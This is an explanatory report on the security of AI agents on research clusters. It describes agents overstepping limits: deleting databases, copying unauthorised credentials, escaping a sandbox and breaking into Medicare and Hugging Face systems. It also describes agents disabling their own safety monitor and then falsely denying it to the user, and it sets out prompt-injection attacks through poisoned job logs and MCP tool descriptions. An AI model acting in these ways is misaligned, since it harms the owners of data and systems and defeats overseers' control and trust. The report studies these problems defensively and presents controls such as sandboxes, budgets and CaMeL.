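Scheduler output is dangerous because an agent that reads the log of a failed job can usually also submit jobs. Injected text could lead it to resubmit the job repeatedly and use up the project's allocation. Li, Niu and colleagues add that schedulers often place different users' jobs on one node, where the jobs may be able to write to the same temporary directory. A centre can prevent this sharing by giving each job a whole node or a private temporary directory, but the log remains a risk.

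The third attack surface is tool descriptions, which can influence an agent before it runs any tool. The fourth is cross-project access. Researchers often belong to several projects, and an agent working on one can usually reach the files of the others. The last involves several agents together. One might write an intermediate file, another read protected data, and a third send the data to an approved outside service. Each agent's log would look ordinary, so an investigator would have to compare all three.

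These surfaces overlap. An attack can easily use scheduler output to get its text to the agent and cross-project access to reach other projects through the diverted agent, as Li's main example does.

### A poisoned log in project A

Li only outlines this example, so some of the details here are illustrative. A scientist who belongs to projects A and B on the same cluster asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The job had read a data file from an outside contributor and copied the file's description into its log. The agent opens the log and finds, among the real error messages, a passage that looks like a diagnostic note and directs it to files in project B, which it then opens.

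Authentication doesn't stop this, because the scientist really did log in and start the agent. Both projects are on the same cluster, so the agent doesn't need a second login to reach project B.

File permissions allow it as well. The operating system compares the account and its groups with the permissions on the file, and members of project B may read project B's files. The check takes three inputs, which are the account, the file and the operation. To refuse the agent it would need the task as a fourth. If R is the set of actions that the account permits and T is the set that the task requires, a hijacked agent acts in

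R \ T

that is, among actions that are in R but not in T. The cluster enforces R, and usually has no record of T at all.

Scheduler accounting may contain no record of the attack, because the agent can read a file without running a job. If the injected text also causes the agent to launch a job, the scheduler records it under the correct account and counts it against an allocation that the scientist is allowed to use. A quota limits how much the agent can use, but it applies in the same way whether the scientist or the attacker wanted the job.

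Network checks also pass. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the harness has to send the provider whatever the agent reads, because the model can't act on a tool result it never receives. The contents of project B's files therefore leave the centre as soon as the agent reads them, by the same route as the log. The centre has approved this connection, and it is encrypted, so software that looks for sensitive data leaving the site may detect only normal traffic. The provider now has the contents, but the attacker still needs a way to collect them. For example, the injected text might also lead the agent to copy them to a folder that the attacker can read. If the centre runs the model on its own machines, the contents don't go to an outside provider, but the agent could still copy them to that folder.

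A log of the agent's actions would show that it opened project B's files right after reading the job log. An investigator would still need to know whether the task required those files, as it might if the two projects shared an input file or a compiled library. Scientists often don't know where a problem lies until they have looked around, and Li leaves open how they should specify the scope of exploratory work. This is the hardest part of Li's proposal, because someone has to define T before the agent starts.

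### Tool servers as a supply chain

A scientist who connects an agent to an MCP server relies on whoever wrote it, as with any downloaded software. Unlike an ordinary program's documentation, an MCP server's tool descriptions can mislead the model as well as people. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in these descriptions. A poisoned description can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the tool described, and the server's developer can change the description after the user has approved the server. Earlier research that Li cites found that an attacker with no access to the model's internals can write a description that steers an agent toward the attacker's tool.

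Honest developers also make mistakes that attackers can exploit. Since 2025, researchers have surveyed public MCP servers for both problems, but their figures measure different things.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 and kept the 583 with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, the site where most developers publish code. They scanned these with a standard tool for finding flaws in source code and report ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Because each server took a lot of work to install, they ran a scanner for MCP-specific problems on a random sample of only 83, and report tool poisoning in 5.5%. That handful of cases suggests that tool poisoning exists outside laboratories, but it is too small to show how common the problem is.

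In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues at Shandong University searched the code of 2,562 MCP applications for calls to sensitive operating system functions. They found that 1,438 applications used network functions, 1,237 used system functions (such as starting other programs), 613 used file functions and 25 used low-level memory functions. The paper describes these as threats, and the counts show how much an attacker could gain by taking control of a server. They don't measure how many servers are faulty, since a server that submits jobs, for example, must use the network.

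Tools that are safe individually can be unsafe together. One tool on a server might block commands that contain certain dangerous words, while another writes files. A caller can then get around the word check by writing a forbidden command to a file and running that file. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations in 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools in *Agent Smith in Action*. A language model proposed ways data could flow from one tool to another, and fixed rules filtered out proposals that did not fit the code. The system produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 31% of which involved several tools.

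The researchers tested 150 of the reports, from 100 servers, by hand in an isolated environment. They confirmed 105 of 130 single-tool reports and 19 of 20 that involved combinations. In those 19 cases, running the last tool alone never produced the harmful effect, so the combination was necessary. Zha and colleagues warn that the 31% describes the reports and does not measure how common the flaws are. They also considered only tools on the same server, so a scientist who connects one server for moving files and another for running code creates combinations that this survey did not examine.

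All three of these surveys analysed code, and a running server may have different settings or access controls. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, studied live servers on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla confirmed 640 working servers, tested 414 of them with software that probes for ten classes of weakness, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the developers. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth. This is not in itself a flaw, because MCP makes authorisation optional and some of the servers may require another kind of key. More worryingly, 687 tools across the confirmed servers could run system commands without any access control.

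Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers measured in one round were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to hasty deployment without security review, although some of the servers may have been short-lived experiments. The survey could not reach servers that run on a user's own machine, such as those of Pan and colleagues.

Far fewer flaws appear in public records. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of known software flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) starts with 119 CVE records and finds only 24 that concern MCP, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. Most of the 24 are critical or high in severity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) uses security notices and bug reports from GitHub as well as CVE records, and finds 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

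The difference between 53 known vulnerabilities and 27,123 automated reports could mean that most flaws remain undiscovered, or that many of the reports would matter little in practice. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge of MCP's risks comes largely from security scanners whose reliability is unclear. The sample that Zha and colleagues checked by hand supports their own tool, but not the other scanners.

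Popularity is a poor guide for a scientist choosing a server. The security company TrendAI analyzed 9,695 servers in *Stars Don’t Save You* and found that neither popularity, recent activity nor a directory's verification badge reliably indicated security. The Shandong group found more sensitive function calls in total among the least popular servers, but that may be partly because there are many such servers. Maintenance is also a concern, as *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classifies more than half of 8,401 projects as abandoned or of little value.

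None of these surveys focuses on scientific servers. An adapter that a facility writes and maintains for its own services may be much better than the average public server. But Rhea creates tools during a task from a large public collection of bioinformatics programs, so some of the text the agent reads may come from the people who document those programs.

### How often injection succeeds

The first widely used test was AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 tasks and 629 security cases in simulated email, banking, travel and office applications. It measures both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds, because an agent that refused every task would be secure but useless. Models and attackers are now much stronger, so results from 2024 are mainly of historical interest.

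The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. It has worked with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers to build a benchmark from the winning entries. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of a computer through its graphical interface. A successful attack leads to serious harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files.

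A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and 24% to 53% of the time against most of the others. These results are recent but do not cover Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has since released and which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

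In these results, newer models resist almost all injections. For tool use, the category closest to MCP, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. A research centre might reasonably conclude that the problem will soon disappear.

But a low rate for one attempt can become a high rate over many. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

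1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1%, the formula gives a chance of at least one success of about 1.5% for 15 attempts and 63% for 1,000. It tends to overstate the danger because real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, and a model will often respond to the same text in the same way. Still, a thousand attempts is not many for text in a public database that agents read every day.

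A determined attacker also changes the text after each failure. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give false reassurance, and reports a second kind of test for coding agents. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on 40 scenarios, then gives it 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan recently built a stronger version by training Shade for longer on more varied attacks. The table compares the results for three Claude models. The probes in the last column are a safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

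| Model | Fixed benchmark, 15 attempts | Earlier Shade, share of attempts | Stronger Shade, share of attempts | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

With 200 attempts and no probes, the stronger Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in all 40 against each of the other two models. With probes, a much smaller share of attempts succeeded, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. An attack success rate of 12.8% therefore gives users little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

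Fable 5.1's results include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity content block a request. In the test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijacking. That is encouraging, but the two models did not face the same attacks, because the filters choose requests by their content. A similar filter passes some biology requests to Opus 5, which was hijacked in most attempts when it had no probes. A microbiologist's agent may therefore sometimes run on a different model from the one whose results the microbiologist looked up.

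Results also change quickly as attackers improve. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts on a restricted coding task. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September the weak point was coding, while on graphical interfaces Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. The models and tests differ, so these figures don't form a trend, but a rate of zero in one test offers little assurance about the next attacker.

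Anthropic replies that Shade has advantages that real attackers usually lack. Shade practises on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers don't know exactly how the target's agent works and are more likely to be discovered the more they try. This is a fair point about strangers on the internet, but it applies less well to a research cluster, where a malicious collaborator may know the directory layout and the usual tasks, and can practise with the same model and harness on a private computer. Agents may also read a file in shared storage many times, which gives the attacker repeated attempts without further effort. A failed attempt leaves only some odd text in a log that perhaps no person will read.

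The attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark also aim at obvious harm, such as destroying data. An instruction to look in one more directory resembles ordinary debugging, so a model may find it harder to recognise as an attack. The low rates for destructive actions therefore don't show how a model would respond to the log in project A.

Researchers have begun to build more relevant tests. *INFUSE* (2026) replaces AgentDojo's office applications with a command line, which many agents also use on clusters. The agent issues one command per turn inside an isolated container, and the benchmark automatically checks for effects such as changes to protected files. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with planted instructions on a batch-scheduled system, but these test whether a defence blocks the resulting job launches, not how often a model follows the instructions.

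Li plans a benchmark called TaskBound to fill this gap. Each scenario would pair a user's task with an explicit policy on what the task allows, and fixed rules would determine whether the agent had violated that policy. The scenarios would include Slurm commands, files belonging to particular projects, and silent changes to scientific parameters or data filters. Such a change could spoil a result without leaking or deleting anything, and AgentDojo's office tasks have no equivalent. In July 2026 Li described TaskBound as under development, and no release had appeared by early December.

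## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can destroy a colleague's data without reading any malicious text. Sometimes it makes a mistake, such as putting the wrong path in a delete command. At other times it goes beyond what the user asked for in pursuit of its goal.

Users of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, already run agents there to write code and manage Slurm jobs. LUMI's *AI agent guide* lists ten categories of problems, and only two, malicious software packages and prompt injection, involve an attacker. The guide reports no incidents, so the table below pairs its warnings with the closest reported events.

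| Damage to | LUMI's warning | Closest reported event |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Agents can change, overwrite or delete files without confirmation, and the file systems have no backups | Agents deleted home directories, company databases and a learned society's files |
| The cluster's stability | Runaway loops and constant queries to Slurm can disrupt shared equipment | Agents caused an outage of a software-package service inside OpenAI |
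| A project's allocation | Agents may submit jobs, and may not know the cluster's limits | A consultant's checks caught wrong scheduler settings before anyone used them |
| Confidential data | File contents and secrets may reach the model's provider or other users | An agent published an internal OpenAI result |
| Other people's systems | Not listed | Agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal |

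Most of these events happened at companies. A research centre has little reason to publicise a user's lost files, so published reports are a poor guide to how often such accidents happen at research centres.

### Deleted files

In July, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that this most often happened when the user had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the computer without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). The model tried to create a temporary directory by changing HOME, the setting that stores the location of the user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. On a cluster, a similar mistake in a project's shared directory could delete a whole group's work.

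The agent may also choose the wrong target. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a user who approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

Backups may not help if the agent can reach them too. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on 24 April an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* records a similar loss at DataTalks.Club, a course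 platform, where an agent reportedly deleted the database and its automatic snapshots.

The closest case at a research body comes from The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the other cases. The blog reports that a Claude Code agent's deletion script ran for four minutes at the Mythic Society, apparently the learned society in Bengaluru, before the agent noticed and tried to stop it. Recovery software could still list the filenames, but the drive had already erased the contents.

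### Unstable systems and wasted allocations

In May, a member of the Wellcome Sanger Institute asked a mailing list for cluster specialists how others were addressing the risks of agents. Dag (2026) replied in *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* that agents were surprisingly useful for running clusters, but feared that less careful users would lose or leak data. Dag makes the agent check every command and setting against a collection of technical documentation, and estimates that this check finds a mistake or an invented setting 90% of the time. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that an agent without such a check would often submit a badly configured job.

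The cost grows if the agent keeps resubmitting such a job. If a job uses n nodes for h hours and the agent submits it r times, the project pays for

r × n × h

node-hours. A 16-node job that fails after six hours costs 96 node-hours, so an agent that submits it ten times without fixing the fault spends 960.

LUMI also warns about load on shared services and says its staff may terminate disruptive processes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an outage of this kind happened inside the company on 4 July, when sustained activity by agents took down Artifactory, a service from which they installed software packages. The agents had been using Artifactory to exchange messages without authorisation, but the outage was a side effect.

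In another OpenAI test, an agent whose commands kept hanging tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. On a shared login node, the operating system would normally protect other users' processes from such a command, but the scientist whose account the agent was using could lose everything running there under that account.

### Confidential data

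Because an outside model provider receives whatever the agent reads, LUMI tells users never to process sensitive or confidential data with agents, and to use synthetic data instead. It also warns that providers may keep queries, and that other users may be able to see code included directly in a command.

These are warnings, but an agent has also published an internal result by mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The researchers told it to post its results only to Slack, their internal messaging service. It instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a way around the block. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen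 the method, and six successive record entries cite it. A scientist's agent could face the same conflict if a software package's README contains a request for users to contribute their improvements.

### Other people's systems

In June, an OpenAI research team asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. It tried to obtain non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics, where it read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file.

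OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had tried different techniques to get the information it was looking for (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). This suggests that the agent was persistent in an ordinary research task, although no independent study of its reasoning has appeared.

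The break-in happened on 19 June, but OpenAI only found it in August, during a review of billions of past runs. The company told the agency on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was much larger. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

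Two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark scored them. Many already had the flag but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI emphasizes attempts to look up solutions online more than METR does, but agrees that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents going. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

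Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that attacking real companies was outside their task, but most carried on. Some refused. One agent paused because it had doubts, then resumed after another agent posted "GO". METR's account of the agents' motives is the best available but not conclusive, because METR relied heavily on AI agents that it calls often unreliable to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

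AI agents can do damage without an attacker. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

### Routine instructions and weakened monitoring

By October, OpenAI had introduced stricter isolation and promised universal monitoring for its most capable internal models. Two agents then weakened that monitoring during ordinary engineering work (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

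In one case, a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from Slack and told it not to post there while searching. The agent at first judged that this rule did not cover a monitor's automatic safety alerts. It later decided that the rule did cover them and had a second agent suppress them. The monitor continued to record problems but no longer notified anyone.

In the other case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the first agent delegated the work, it weakened this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both it and the agent it delegated to then took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. The first agent told the user that the work was done and, when asked directly, denied having removed the monitor.

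Neither run stopped automatically. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested the agents' behavior could be "benign" over-persistence. The company says it has no satisfying explanation yet, and it also wants to test whether its models tend to evade monitoring specifically. The false denial is hard to attribute to a misread instruction.

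### From OpenAI's machines to a scientist's cluster

The Hugging Face attack is the least like scientific work. The agents were assigned to break into software, and they ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions. The attack also involved hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries, whereas a scientist may run just one agent. This difference may shrink as programmes like the Genesis Mission connect thousands of agents.

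The Medicare case is closer to scientific work, because a scientist might well ask an agent to gather statistics for a research question. In the October cases, the work was routine, and OpenAI already required an automatic reviewer for all internal use of Codex. It expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, and has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

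A scientist's safeguards depend on the harness and on how it connects to the model. Full-access mode removes some of them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that, for outside developers, the company can stop some conversations automatically but can only send alerts about others. This monitoring does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI also warns that, even with monitoring, an action may finish before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the request does not undo the action.

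Scientists' agents often have broad credentials and run for hours unattended, as OpenAI's did. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a case that could easily have happened on a cluster. A user asked an agent to keep a data-processing pipeline running. When a remote job could not read its files, the agent searched hidden credential stores and copied access tokens to the remote machine, neither of which the user had authorised, and then restarted the job.

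OpenAI found such behaviour more common in GPT-5.6 Sol than in its predecessor, and suspects that greater persistence at high reasoning effort is partly responsible. Standing instructions that stress persistence can make the behaviour worse. A scientist who tells an agent to keep trying overnight until a job works is giving it a similar instruction.

OpenAI also says the absolute rates remain low, but its figures come from its own coding work and don't give a rate for research clusters. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI developers. Anthropic found its own incidents only when it looked for them after OpenAI's disclosure, about five months after the earliest one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. It reviewed 141,006 runs. A centre that has never done such a review can't conclude much from having no recorded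 incidents.

### Why a filter for malicious text misses these failures

A filter for injected instructions can prevent harm only when someone has injected them. Let I be the event that an agent meets malicious text during a run, and H the event that it causes harm. Then

P(H) = P(I) × P(H | I) + (1 − P(I)) × P(H | not I)

The filter reduces only the first term. As an invented example, suppose an agent encounters malicious text in one run in 10,000 and half of those runs cause harm, while one in 1,000 of the remaining runs causes harm by accident. Accidents would then cause about 20 times as much harm as attacks, and a perfect filter would prevent only about 5% of the total. Most harm can therefore come from runs without an injection, even when an injection makes a run far more likely to cause harm.

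In the contest and the October cases, the agents acted on legitimate text, including the contest's rules, a request not to post messages and a reference program. Checking who has authority to give instructions might have caught the "GO" message between agents, but it would not have caught a wrong directory name.

Checking each action separately can also fail, because steps that look acceptable alone may add up to something the user would have refused. OpenAI now has a monitor that examines a long run as a whole and can pause it. A container that exposes only one project's files protects the other projects whether the agent is careless or hijacked, unless the agent finds a way out, as OpenAI's model did in an hour.

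## How can an agent's authority be limited to its task?

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its work requires. For an agent, this means task-scoped authority, or permission limited to what one assigned task requires. An agent investigating a failed job needs that job's log and input files, and perhaps a short test run. It doesn't need access to the scientist's other projects, even though the scientist's account has it.

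As before, let R be the set of actions that the account permits and T the set that the task requires. A facility can rarely enforce T exactly, but it can add controls. If control i allows the set of actions Eᵢ, the agent can do only what every control allows:

E = R ∩ E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ

Controls can err by allowing actions that the task does not need (E \ T) or by blocking legitimate work (T \ E). The formula assumes that the agent can't get around a control, but agents can get around several controls that research centres use today.

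### Tokens and tool lists

Globus scopes limit which services and protected collections an agent can reach, but not what it does inside them.

An MCP server can restrict an agent more than the server's token does, because the agent can request only the actions that the server offers as tools. Developers differ widely in how many tools they offer. Glama's *globus-mcp* lists ten for the official Globus server, while Purdue University's Globus server has 26.

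| Action | Official server | Purdue's server |
|---|---|---|
| Find and browse storage | Yes | Yes |
| Copy files | Yes | Yes, also in batches |
| Create folders and rename files | No | Yes |
| Delete files | No | Yes, with two different tools |
| Cancel a transfer | No | Yes |
| Run code on a remote machine | Python functions and shell commands | Python functions, with any packages they need |

The official server has no delete tool, but an agent can still delete files because the server also gives it access to Globus Compute. The agent can delete a folder by registering the shell command "rm -r results" and submitting it to any machine where the scientist may use Compute. An agent with a tool that runs arbitrary code can do anything the account permits on the machine where the code runs, however few other tools it has. Leaving out a delete tool may still prevent some accidents, because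 the agent has to write a command to delete anything.

A scientist can also start the official server with only its Transfer tools. The agent then has five tools, none of which deletes files or runs code. The agent can still copy confidential data to any collection the scientist can write to, or overwrite one file with another.

Purdue RCAC's *RCAC MCP Servers* describes two other servers from the university's computing centre. One runs shell commands over the scientist's own SSH connection (the usual encrypted login to a remote machine), so the agent has all the access the scientist has there. The other only searches the centre's documentation, and Purdue can safely let anyone use it without a login.

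Charles University's *AI Interfaces for Chimera* describes two servers that partly limit what an agent can do on a cluster in Prague. The Slurm server lets an agent submit jobs from templates, read the logs of the user's own jobs and handle files in the user's work directory. A security setting can hide riskier tools, such as those for custom scripts. The archive server packs and unpacks archives, and renames its output if a file with that name already exists. But it accepts paths outside the work directory, so an agent might pack a folder from elsewhere and unpack it into the work directory, where the Slurm server can read it. Charles University warns that these guardrails are not a security sandbox.

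### Checks on tool arguments

A job submission tool can be harmless or very expensive depending on its arguments, so a server can check the arguments too. Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026), in *ASCEND*, describe a system in which an agent on a researcher's laptop runs jobs on clusters in North Carolina. The system's submission tool, hpcrun, checks each request against fixed rules before anything reaches the scheduler. They tested it with 30 requests that broke a rule, some of which hid the violation in an environment variable or behind six megabytes of padding. The tool rejected 29 and held the other for approval because that request asked for 10 node-hours, above the automatic approval limit of 8.

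It also rejected 3 of 14 legitimate requests. It searches for forbidden words and can't distinguish a command from a comment, so it rejected a README with instructions not to do something.

A more serious weakness is that the agent doesn't have to use hpcrun. It has an ordinary shell under the researcher's account and can submit jobs with Slurm's sbatch command, as it did in all four scientific cases that Liu and colleagues report. A check on submissions limits an agent only if it has no other route to the scheduler. Liu and colleagues also cite dtu-hpc-mcp, an independent project that restricts the available operations and caps resource use.

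Some policies depend on the situation, such as one that allows large deletions only at weekends. *InfrastructureSentinel* (Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues) uses a second language model, the guardian, to apply such policies, which are written in plain English. The guardian checks the user's message, the agent's choice of tools, each call just before it runs, and the outcome. In tests at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the system detected more than 85% of indirect prompt injections, while a single filtering model detected 25%. It blocked fewer than 10% of legitimate requests.

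Kumar and colleagues report a detection rate of only "more than 50%" for violations that depended on context, which are the closest to the actions of a hijacked authorised agent. Like the agent, the guardian is a language model that reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

### Sandboxes, budgets and network limits

A sandbox restricts a program whatever code it runs, so it can restrict an agent that writes its own functions. If a container includes only project A's folder, programs inside it can't open project B's files. On a cluster, however, much of the agent's work runs outside the container. Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a guide for Harvard users, warns that Slurm commands stall inside the agent's sandbox and tells users to run those commands outside it. The agent can then submit a job that runs on another node, outside the sandbox,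 with all the account's permissions. To restrict these jobs too, the centre must run them in a similar container.

A container also does not protect the data inside it from the agent. Charles University offers an experimental container in which the agent has an unrestricted shell, and warns that the project folder inside holds real data.

Spending ceilings limit the damage from runaway jobs. A ceiling on each request isn't enough, because an agent can submit many jobs, so the limit has to cover the total. If job i requests nᵢ nodes for hᵢ hours, a budget of B node-hours requires

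Σ nᵢhᵢ ≤ B

The check has to use the hours requested, because nobody knows the hours used until the job ends. Liu and colleagues propose a contract that specifies the allowed operation, project folder, cluster, resources and budget. Their example allows two retries and 8 GPU-hours, but hpcrun so far enforces only a per-request limit. Slurm can cap an account's total use, but the cap also restricts the scientist's own jobs unless the agent has a separate account.

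Duke University tells agents to send commands through a connection that runs them inside a Slurm job, and a watchdog program ends the job when it has been idle for a while. This saves computing time but doesn't limit an agent that stays busy. Even a small budget doesn't prevent data theft, because reading a file uses almost none of it.

A firewall can stop a program from sending stolen data to an attacker's server, but it must still allow the connection to the model's provider. Protected data can leave through that connection, as in Li's poisoned-log example. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected instruction can also get sensitive data out in a plausible email if the sandbox permits outgoing mail.

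Files that Globus moves between storage systems also bypass a firewall around the agent's machine. A centre that wants to control where data goes therefore needs both the firewall and a list of the collections the agent may copy to.

### The safety layer at the University of Southern California

The University of Southern California (USC) combines several of these controls on its Discovery and Endeavour clusters, which thousands of people share. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes three layers of control that take effect whenever someone starts the supplied version of Claude Code or Codex.

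The model first reads a file of local rules, such as storage quotas and what work belongs on login nodes, but these are only guidance. Next, a settings file allows some actions, denies others, such as access to private SSH keys, and requires the user's approval for the rest. Users can't loosen these settings because only administrators can edit the file. Finally, a script called precheck.sh examines each shell command or file action before it runs, then blocks it, prompts the user or allows it, and logs the decision.

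The script enforces rules that depend on context. It blocks heavy computation on a login node, with an instruction to move the work into a Slurm job. It also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's project directory, even if file permissions would allow them. Users see each Slurm script before the agent submits it.

Staff tested precheck.sh with hundreds of invented tool calls, without executing any of them. They then tested the agents in more than sixty real scenarios on the clusters during a maintenance window and adjusted the rules.

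The script checks the command that starts a program, but not what the program does afterwards. A Python program that deletes a folder therefore looks much like any other, although on a login node the user has to approve it first. The protection for other groups' data covers destructive commands, so an agent could probably still read another project's files. Users can also install their own copy of Codex, which the central settings may not control. USC CARC acknowledges that a hard boundary also needs network and credential controls.

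Purdue also tried central settings but gave them up. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that users install and configure their own harnesses, which a system-wide file does not reliably control. Purdue now publishes descriptions of its clusters for agents to read and leaves permissions to the users. USC's layer is still useful against accidents, because most scientists have no reason to bypass it. It protects less well against a hijacked agent, which needs to find only one harmful command that the script doesn't recognise.

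### Separating instructions from data

The controls above limit what an agent can do once something has misled it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, aims to prevent untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions in the first place. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which uses two language models and an interpreter:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not see the contents of any file or web page that the program will read.
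2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
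5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. Each policy is a short Python function.

For the failed job in project A, the privileged model might write this program:

```
log  = read_file("/projects/A/run17/job.log")
path = quarantined_model("Which input file does the error name?", log)
text = read_file(path)
show_user(quarantined_model("What is wrong with this file?", text))
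```

Suppose the log contains an injected instruction to submit fifty jobs. The instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that submits jobs and the quarantined model has no tools. But the injected text might instead lead the quarantined model to return the path of a file in project B. The third line would then read that file, following the program's plan exactly but with the wrong data. To prevent this, CaMeL needs a policy that refuses paths outside project A when they come from the log.

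The policies therefore matter as much as the two models. In new runs reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but it completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

The same tests revealed a way to bypass the separation between the two models. When the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions. A scientist who tells an agent to follow the installation steps in a README may create the same vulnerability.

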